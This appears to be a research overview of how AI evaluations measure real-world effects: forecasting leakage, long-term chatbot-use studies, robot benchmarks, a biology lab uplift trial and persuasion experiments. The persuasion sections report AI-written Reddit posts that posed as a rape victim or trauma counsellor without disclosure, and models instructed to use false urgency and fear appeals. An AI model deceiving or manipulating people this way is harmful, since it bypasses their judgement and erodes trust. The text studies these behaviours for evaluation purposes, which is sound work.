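Evaluators can test a model in minutes on past decisions whose results are already known. For example, they could give it a company's records from 2019, ask which of two products the company should invest in, and check the answer against what happened by 2022. But a model trained on text from 2025 may have already learned the outcome. Removing the company's name may not help if the model recognises the details, and a search tool can return pages updated after the event.

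Using only recent results reduces but doesn't remove the risk that the model's training data contains information about them. Suppose a model's training data ends in January, and an evaluator tests it in June on a twelve-month project that finished in May. The model can't have read the result, but the project began the previous May, so the model may have read nine months of news about how it was going.

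Past records also show only what followed from the choices people made, not what an untried plan would have achieved. Petersson gives an example from the Stockholm café. When the company asked GPT-5.5 to justify the opening hours, the agent replied that they were the best ones because the café had no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at other times. An evaluator who grades new plans against old records can make the same mistake.

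Live forecasting tests avoid the leak by asking about events that haven't happened yet. ForecastBench, a benchmark that began in 2024, works this way. The model gives a probability, and the evaluator waits for the answer. A common scoring rule is the Brier score,

score = (f − o)²

where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

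Predictions about slow projects can take months to score, so test builders have a reason to prefer questions that settle within weeks. They could shorten the wait by asking about projects that started long ago and are about to report results. If a model predicted the results of a two-year trial a month before publication, the evaluator would wait only a month. A good score would be evidence that the model understands causes whose effects take a long time to appear. It wouldn't show that the model can make a good plan or revise one as news comes in, because a forecaster only has to judge plans that other people made.

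### People who use chatbots for months

Results are also slow when an AI system gradually changes the people who use it. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's immediate outputs from the long-term consequences of its use, and argue that benchmarks capture only the outputs. Grading a chatbot's answers can't show whether it makes people lonelier, so researchers have to study its users over time.

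*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice, which made nine conditions. The final sample was 981 people.

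Differences between the conditions were small. After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice ended slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, but these advantages faded with heavy use. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than people who could choose their own.

Across all conditions, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't separate its effect from that of, say, the holidays. People who chatted for longer each day were lonelier and more dependent at the end, but they chose how long to chat, and lonely people may have chosen to chat more. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and nobody averaged more than 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

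Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer study, *Living with AI Companions*. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about twelve months later. Most of the 63% who did not take part again had left Prolific, the website through which the researchers had recruited them. Of the 439 people surveyed twice, 108 had stopped using the chatbots.

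People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and sustained use was associated with lower well-being. A person whose early use was one standard deviation above average was predicted to lose only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations of well-being through continued use. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the association.

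Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that chatbots displace human company. They may be right, but they measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as well-being and current chatbot use, so people may have lost touch with friends before turning to chatbots. The study also had no comparison group of people who had never used the service, and the researchers couldn't see when Character.AI changed its models.

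The dropout adds more uncertainty. People who used the chatbots heavily at the start were less likely to return, as were people with higher well-being. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction, but no correction can recover what happened to people who left for reasons the first survey didn't measure. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users come to serious harm, and 10% of them answer a second survey, compared with 40% of everyone else. The researchers would hear from 370 people, about the same share as in the real study, and would find that 10 of them, or 2.7%, had been harmed, when the true figure was 10%.

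Studies like these can detect common changes that develop within a year and that people can report in a questionnaire, such as loneliness, dependence or less time with friends. To show that chatbots caused the changes, the studies would also need a randomly chosen group without a chatbot.

Trials would probably miss rare harms. If a chatbot caused a crisis in one user in 1,000, a trial of 981 people would have a 37% chance of including no cases. At one in 10,000, the chance would be 91%, although a service with 100 million users would harm 10,000 people. Only monitoring after release covers enough people to find harms this rare.

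They would also miss harms to people outside the sample. Both surveys of Character.AI users included only adults, although Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which about three quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion. When someone spends their evenings with a chatbot, their friends and relatives lose company too, but a survey of users doesn't include them. If chatbot use became common enough to make whole communities less sociable, people who never used chatbots would also be lonelier, and a comparison between users and non-users would understate the harm.

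## What do evaluations show about action in the physical world?

An AI model can affect the physical world by controlling a machine, such as a robot arm, or by telling a person what to do. The result also depends on the machine's hardware or on how well the person understands and carries out the advice, and a written test measures neither. A model may describe perfectly how to thread a needle and still fail to thread one with a robot hand, and a person who reads the description may fail too.

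### What simulated robots leave out

Evaluators often test robot control in simulation, where software calculates how a robot and the objects around it would move. A simulator can run many copies of a test at once, start each from the same position and let a robot fall over without breaking anything. It can also pause while the model computes its next command. Real objects keep moving during that time, which is a problem for language models because they respond slowly. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, lists the delay between commands as one of these models' remaining limitations.

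A simulator also contains only the difficulties its designers put in. *LabVLA* (2026) presents a robot-control model for scientific laboratories, tested mostly on a simulated bench. According to the paper, real laboratories add equipment that drifts out of adjustment, chemicals that vary, contamination and unexpected failures. The real-robot tests covered only four tasks on one type of arm.

Real trials are scarcer because they run at normal speed, occupy a robot and usually need someone to put the objects back. The robotics company XDOF runs a real-world benchmark, Ember-0, in which a two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that six workstations can finish all 480 attempts in a day, and that people label the failed grasps and collisions. With 30 attempts per task, a success rate near 50% has a margin of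 error of about 18 percentage points. Cutting the margin to five points would take about 385 attempts per task, or 13 days for one model.

### How well AI controls robots

In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised each task five times, keeping only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempted it in ten new scenes. The rooms, lighting and details differed, so memorising one room would not have been enough. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. If the episodes were independent, the 95% interval would be about 51% to 70%. The choice of tasks probably adds more uncertainty, since ten other tasks could have given a very different score.

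GPT-6.2 Astra also took the Ember-0 test and succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed before. Earlier models had failed all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt.

We can't use the gap between 61% and 41% to measure what the simulation left out, because the two tests used different robots and different tasks. An evaluator would have to run the same tasks on the same robot in both settings.

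Success also varies greatly between tasks that look alike. Google DeepMind (2026) introduced Gemini Robotics 2, a family of robot-control models, in July. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the company's results:

| Robot | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with fingered hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
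| | Ziplock task | 40% |
| | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Dustpan task | 32% |
| Arms with simple grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Putting together sets of tools | 78.9% |
| | Picking up and placing objects | 74.2% |

The robot was far better at removing a bulb than at fitting one, probably because fitting requires lining up the thread first. A benchmark with only one of these tasks would give a misleading impression of how well the robot handles light bulbs, let alone household work.

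A high success rate on a real job may not carry over to other work. Suppose a humanoid robot packed parts on a factory's production line with a 95% success rate. It would have to cope with real parts and friction, which a simulator may get wrong. But a production line repeats a narrow job in a place built to be predictable, so the result would not be evidence that the robot could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. At that success rate, a robot that handled 1,000 parts in a shift would also leave about 50 for someone else to deal with.

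### The choice of controls

A language model needs software to connect it to a robot, and the choice of software affects its score as much as a scaffold affects a coding agent's. The model can set the angle of every joint itself, or it can give commands such as "walk forward" to a separate controller that keeps the robot upright. Anthropic tested several such arrangements and found that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a trained controller. Scores from the second arrangement therefore measure the model and controller together. An evaluator who tested only joint control could greatly underestimate what the model can do with a trained controller.

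Language models have nevertheless overtaken systems built for robots on some rankings. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) places language models first and second among all robot-control systems. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. The results were very good after five rounds, but this is one demonstration, chosen by an employee of the developer.

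Playground, which sells robot evaluations, measures progress by a system's odds of beating an older model called π0. The best system's odds rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous year. Odds can make progress look larger than it is, because a system that goes from winning 90% of contests to winning 99% multiplies its odds by 11. Playground also reports a figure that is easier to interpret, the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 25% to 43% in the same three months, a fast rise that still left more than half the tasks below the 80% level.

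Predictions about which physical tasks will stay hard have also been wrong. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch. Robots did both using only cameras, after training on video of people operating them by remote control.

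In automated laboratories, doing the work may be easier than judging the result. A program can check whether a robot arm moved a sample from one tray to another, but finding out what the sample contains can take an expert, who may still be wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reviews several of these laboratories, including A-Lab, which combined robotics and machine learning to make inorganic materials. In January 2026, A-Lab's researchers published a correction that revised their claims about which materials were new and whether the syntheses had worked.

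### A robot dog with and without AI help

Some experiments measure how much a model helps people use a robot. For *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams. Both teams had to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, but only one could use Claude. That team finished more of the tasks and took about half as long.

In a follow-up also called *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 most of the tasks to do alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands.

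| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four tasks that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

The first comparison is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because it has only one team on each side. The team without Claude got stuck connecting to the robot, and one member who knew how to connect might have removed much of the difference. The second comparison is more convincing because the gap is large and Opus 4.7's times were similar in all three trials.

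Most of the measured tasks, however, were programming tasks that happened to involve a robot, such as reading its camera or detecting the ball in an image. Opus 4.7 failed at the final task, returning the ball to the start automatically. It could move the dog behind the ball but not control the push. People using a handheld controller had managed this in the first experiment by watching where the ball went and correcting their next move. The human teams' programs had failed too, although a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote one that worked. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do the same with more time and better scaffolding.

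### How an uplift study works

The largest uplift study to take place in a biology laboratory is the work of a research organisation called Active Site. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe a randomised trial with 153 novices. Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work had ten participants or fewer, or lasted only a short time. The trial ran as follows:

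1. The researchers advertised around Boston for adults with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most of those who joined were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. All of them received safety training and a four-hour lesson on using AI models.
2. An independent statistician assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group by chance. Talent, motivation and earlier study should therefore be similar in both groups, apart from random differences.
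3. The internet group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, and could read discussion forums but not post. Firewalls blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The AI group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some answers.
4. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had goals but no instructions.
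5. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from. The main outcome, registered in advance, was success at three core tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The comparison group's tools affect the result as much as the AI group's do. People without AI can still learn a great deal from videos and textbooks, so the trial measures only what the models add to those. A comparison group with no internet would have made the models look more useful than they are.

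A study also needs enough participants. Its statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For 90% power with a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 8.57 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. Hong and colleagues planned for rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. The formula gives 72 people per group, close to the 75 they aimed for.

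The tasks were much harder than expected, and only 6.6% of the internet group completed all three. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising that rate to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the improvement only 36% of the time. By a power calculation, detecting it 90% of the time would have required about 440 people per group, nearly six times as many as took part.

### What the laboratory trial found

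Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI greatly reducing the success rate, having no effect, or more than doubling it. The trial gives no sign that mid-2025 models let large numbers of novices complete the whole sequence, but it can't rule out that they helped a few.

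The models may have helped with individual tasks. In cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, even on a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement and is easier to pass. Among people who attended nearly all sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. But dropping people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, so the first result is safer to rely on. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

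Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered one. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked within tasks, which suggests that people with AI got further before they failed. The results for these steps aren't independent, though, because someone who never reaches the third step can't reach the fourth.

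Most forecasters had expected a bigger effect. On average, experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had expected success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and each other's forecasts.

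The trial also left out parts of a real project. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. These omissions made the work easier, but participants could study only during sessions and couldn't ask a person for help, which made it harder.

### Written tests and laboratory work

Novices gain much more from AI on written tests than on physical tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did computer-based tasks. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). Scale Labs ran the study with university researchers and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.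 It reports that novices with AI also beat trained experts on several of the tests.

This fourfold gain can't be compared directly with the laboratory trial's 1.42, because the largest possible ratio depends on how well people do without AI. Since 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, even a perfect assistant could have raised that rate only 1.8-fold. The core sequence left far more room for improvement, but the estimate there was too imprecise to conclude much from. The two trials are consistent with AI helping less in the laboratory, but they don't show how much less.

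Some of the loss happens before anyone enters a laboratory. In the written study, novices with AI generally did worse than the models did alone, so they lost some of the models' knowledge when they asked for it or decided whether to trust the answer. An evaluator who tests only the model will miss this loss in any subject.

Scores are also lower on tests that are closer to laboratory work, even when they involve no physical action. *LABBench2* (2026) replaced an older set of biology questions with more realistic ones, in which the model may have to find a document and write its own answer. Accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model. For *LabBench*, an unrelated benchmark, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents real laboratory records up to the moment of a decision and asked what to do next. The best agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments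 well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge to choose the next one. An expert might give such a hint without noticing, but a novice wouldn't know which hint to give.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, because the images in published papers leave out much of the ambiguity of daily work. All these tests still end with an answer on a screen. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that in actual research, scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

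### The dispute over tacit knowledge

In a laboratory, tacit knowledge includes how hard to press and what a healthy sample looks like. Some researchers think the need for this knowledge means that a model's high score on a written test doesn't translate into real ability, because a novice given perfect instructions will still fail for lack of practice. Others think the barrier is low and falling, because models give better advice, can interpret photographs and can help with each step as it happens.

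The participants' own reports give the first view some support. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and the AI group had a lower opinion of the models in the eighth week than in the second. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone do a task may teach manual skills better than reading about it.

The pattern of successes fits this view less well. Experts had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half the internet group managed it within eight weeks. Participants struggled more with molecular cloning, which involves assembling pieces of DNA. Part of that task is computer analysis, which language models should be able to help with, but the models often gave wrong answers.

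Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined this failure in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND. Using the participants' notebooks, they found that only 29 people in the AI group had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt at the cloning task. The original analysis had counted 56 as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several materials, some right and some wrong. Because only 12 of the 56 finished the task, the original count made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

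The success rate for the hands-on part is 21% if it is calculated as 12 of 56 people, and 41% if it is calculated as 12 of the 29 who had the right materials and method. If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right choices, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have finished instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly despite bad advice may also have been better at lab work. Correct advice alone would also not have been enough for most people, since 17 of these 29 still failed.

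Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes found in earlier models, and handle badly written questions better. This supports the prediction that a new trial would find more uplift, but it doesn't measure uplift, because no novice used the newer models' advice in a laboratory.

Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They and their colleagues at SecureBio estimate how long a novice needs to learn each:

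| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They conclude that lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard, because some harmful projects might need only the easier skills. The distinction between easier and harder skills is useful, and the cell culture result supports their estimate for basic skills. Some of their other evidence is weaker, such as the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the thousands of students who enter a yearly biology competition. Degree students usually have teachers and years to learn, so these figures show that many people can acquire the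 skills but not how fast someone could do it alone.

The claim about photographs has little direct support. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and those who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. But people may upload more photographs when their work is going badly, which would hide any benefit. Only an experiment that randomly gave some people access to image analysis could show whether it helps.

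The two sides therefore disagree less about whether tacit knowledge exists than about how often the lack of it stops people. The evidence for mid-2025 models points to both obstacles, since wrong advice seems to have stopped many people in the cloning task and something else stopped most of those who got past it.

### How quickly a trial goes out of date

The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. One of the trial's co-authors noted in a METR post (2026) that developers released four new frontier models during the trial. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as something for the future.

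In a 2026 Anthropic test with 33 participants, biologists with doctorates earned 64% of the marks for written plans with a model, compared with 37% with only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable. This suggests that newer models help experts plan, but the test, like the earlier written ones, didn't include laboratory work. METR points out in its post that trials with expert teams would be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

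Robot results can go out of date even faster. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't connect to Anthropic's robot dog by itself, and by June 2026 Opus 4.7 was finishing most of the tasks in minutes. The success rate on Ember-0 doubled in two months. A failure in a physical test is therefore poor evidence that next year's model will fail, but if a model succeeds, later models will probably be able to do the same thing.

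The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, which METR's post compares with $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark and an estimated $0.4 million for another. The harder requirement was four people's full attention for more than a year. METR's post proposes running a trial about every six months and using the results to check the written tests that developers can give every model between trials. If analysis took as long as it did for Active Site, the models in the latest published trial would always be at least six months old, and sometimes a year old.

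According to the post, this works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that define it), anyone can keep a copy, so the developer can't withdraw the model if a worrying result appears six months later.

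## How is persuasion of real people tested?

Unlike the Active Site trial, where models were meant to help the participants, a persuasion test has a model try to change what participants think or do. The model may succeed more often if participants don't know it is trying to persuade them, which makes it hard to run a realistic test with people who have agreed to take part.

### Persuasion and manipulation

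Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's reasoning instead of appealing to it. Suppose a chatbot has instructions to get someone to move their savings into a certain fund. Accurately explaining the fund's costs and past returns would be rational persuasion, while falsely claiming that the offer closes tonight would be manipulation. Deception is one form of manipulation, but a chatbot can also manipulate without lying, for example by making someone feel guilty for hesitating.

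Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish two kinds of harm. An attempt to manipulate someone is a harm in itself, because it is an attempt to bypass their judgement. If the attempt works and leaves the person worse off, that is a second harm. The EU AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, so it mostly concerns the second kind. Evaluators can count a model's attempts or measure changes in people.

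Most studies measure changes in opinion. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and researchers compare the average with that of a control group. A ten-point effect could mean that everyone moved by ten points, or that one person in ten went from complete disagreement to complete agreement. Fewer studies measure changes in behaviour, such as whether people sign a petition or give away money. Someone can come to support a cause and still do nothing about it.

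### Why the most realistic test is a problem

In the most realistic test, a model would argue with people who don't know they are in an experiment, because the targets of a real influence campaign don't know about it either. There is evidence that awareness matters. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which a model tried to shift people's views in conversation. Some people were randomly assigned to receive a warning beforehand, which gave them some protection.

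Researchers normally need participants' informed consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, the bioethicist Samia Hurst says an ethics committee might waive this requirement if the risks are no greater than those of daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge gained would justify the downsides. The researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Researchers working inside a community need permission from whoever is responsible for it, just as they ask a school's administration before studying its pupils.

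### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran a test of this kind on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that make them reconsider, which gives researchers a public record of persuasion.

The team described its method in a draft called *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025):

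1. A model removed posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. Software randomly assigned each remaining post to a generic reply, a personalised reply or a reply in the forum's own style.
3. For personalised replies, another model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments.
4. Models produced 16 possible replies, and an AI judge picked one in a knockout tournament.
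5. A researcher checked the reply for harmful content. An account then posted it, typically after about 15 minutes, without disclosing that AI had written it.

| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Forum's own style | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human replies | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The table overstates the AI's advantage, because each AI reply was the best of 16 candidates, while the human figure includes everyone's comments, even hasty ones. A comparison with individual users is fairer. Generic replies still did better than about 96% of the forum's most experienced persuaders, and personalised replies did better than about 98% of them.

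The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it excluded posts that were later deleted. If none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the AI's overall rate would fall to about 7%, well above 2.7%. A bigger problem is that some accounts used invented life stories. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor, and a third a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. We can't tell how many deltas came from good arguments and how many from false testimony. A delta also doesn't show whether the poster still held the new view a month later.

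### The objections and the defence

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only afterwards. In their announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the moderators noted that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments and said they would have refused permission. They complained that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments in their approved plan to personalised ones without going back to the ethics committee. They also argued that such experiments harm communities as well as individuals, since people go to the forum to talk to other people. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, similarly asked whether users would still trust that they weren't talking to bots.

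According to Ho (2025), *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, the researchers defended their experiment by arguing that earlier studies used paid participants in artificial settings, and that people who have consented can't show how they would behave when unaware of an attempt to persuade them. They also thought the disruption was negligible. Reddit had hidden the posts of 21 of their 34 accounts within two weeks, and the other 13 made 10 to 15 posts a day on a forum that averages 7,000. They also told the moderators that people on this forum ask for arguments against their own views.

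The moderators replied that the experiment was unnecessary, because OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum. That method is much safer, but it can't fully replace the experiment, because a downloaded discussion can't show how the original poster would have reacted to an argument nobody posted. Someone else has to judge the argument instead.

The researchers were therefore right that their design could reveal something safer ones could not. But this justifies keeping the experiment secret only from the posters, not from the moderators. Hurst said that, as a member of the ethics committee, she would have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing. She also thought the study was probably not low-risk, because it involved posing as a trauma therapist.

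According to Swissinfo, the university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" in advance and recommended informing participants as much as possible and following the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The lead researcher later received a formal warning, the committee promised stricter reviews, and the team decided not to publish.

### Testing persuasion without a human target

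The least realistic substitute is to have one model try to persuade another that simulates a person. Akbulut and colleagues generated such conversations with simulated participants who varied in expertise and stubbornness. This let them collect far more conversations and use more aggressive prompts than would have been acceptable with people. But as with simulated customers, success at persuading a model is weak evidence of how people would respond.

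An evaluator can also test a model's tendency to attempt manipulation, rather than its ability to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues had an AI judge look for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. When they told Gemini 3 Pro to manipulate, it used at least one tactic in 64.5% of replies to simulated participants and 30.3% of replies to real ones. When it had a goal but no instruction to manipulate, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. In both settings, the model used these tactics more often when told to manipulate, but the rates with simulated participants were more than twice those with real people.

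These counts also depend on what the judge labels manipulative. It agreed with outside experts on 95% of clear examples, but with human labels on only 57% of a harder set full of borderline cases. In a small check of borderline cases, the experts' agreement with the judge was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with laypeople was slightly below 0.

### Staged decisions with volunteers

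Staged games are more realistic. Volunteers know they are in a study but don't know what the model is trying to get them to do. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) describes an early example. The Zurich team cited the paper as evidence that models can convince people to take real actions.

Akbulut and colleagues combined staged decisions with random assignment in a study of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Google DeepMind used some of the results when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro under its safety framework. Each participant gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds or chose between two food supplements. The funds and supplements were fictitious. Participants then went into one of three groups:

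- The control group read cards that favoured one option.
- A second group chatted with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive.
- A third group chatted with a model that had the same kind of goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could take actions that seemed real, such as giving up part of their bonus. The researchers then revealed the deception, and participants had to pass a quiz to show that they understood. The table shows how many of the people who initially disagreed switched to the side that the cards or the model favoured:

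| Topic | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and finance, the model persuaded many more people than the cards did, but telling it to manipulate people made little further difference. Counting manipulative tactics would therefore have been a poor predictor of how many people changed their minds. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less persuasion, although the model may have used them mainly on people who were already resisting.

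The health result shows how much the comparison group matters. The health cards quoted apparent reviews from other users and persuaded more people than the cards on other topics. Participants also found the model repetitive and less helpful on health, which Akbulut and colleagues think may be due to its safeguards. Google DeepMind would therefore have learned little about finance from a good result on health. Results also differed significantly between India and the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

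### What makes a model persuasive

The largest trials appear in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the average effect was 9.4 points. Conversations were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The researchers then measured what made models more persuasive:

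| Change | Extra persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.5 points |
| Selecting replies that a second model predicts will persuade (smaller, open models) | 2.3 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Personalising the conversation | 0.4 points |

Larger models were more persuasive, but two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by more than the estimated gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. An evaluator therefore can't predict how persuasive a new model will be from its size alone.

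The third row of the table describes a technique that requires few resources. At each turn, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model chose the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the older GPT-4o. The small model's weights are public, so anyone with the skill to build the selector could do the same. An evaluator who tested the small model only as released would miss about a third of its potential effect.

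The evidence on personalisation is mixed. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), by Salvi and colleagues, describes a trial in which 820 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 82% higher than in debates between people. Without the information, the odds were 21% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By these figures, personalisation raised GPT-4's odds of persuading its opponent by about half.

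Hackenburg and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from personalisation in a far larger sample, and no method they tried added more than one point. The Reddit replies did about equally well with and without personal information. These studies personalised in different ways, so a better method might still work, but the larger trials suggest that simply giving a model someone's details adds little.

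### Persuasion and accuracy

In the 2025 trials, the conditions that made models more persuasive usually also led them to make more checkable claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 81% of the claims they checked were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

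False claims may be a side effect of making many claims rather than the reason people change their minds. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, though this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims also did not add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

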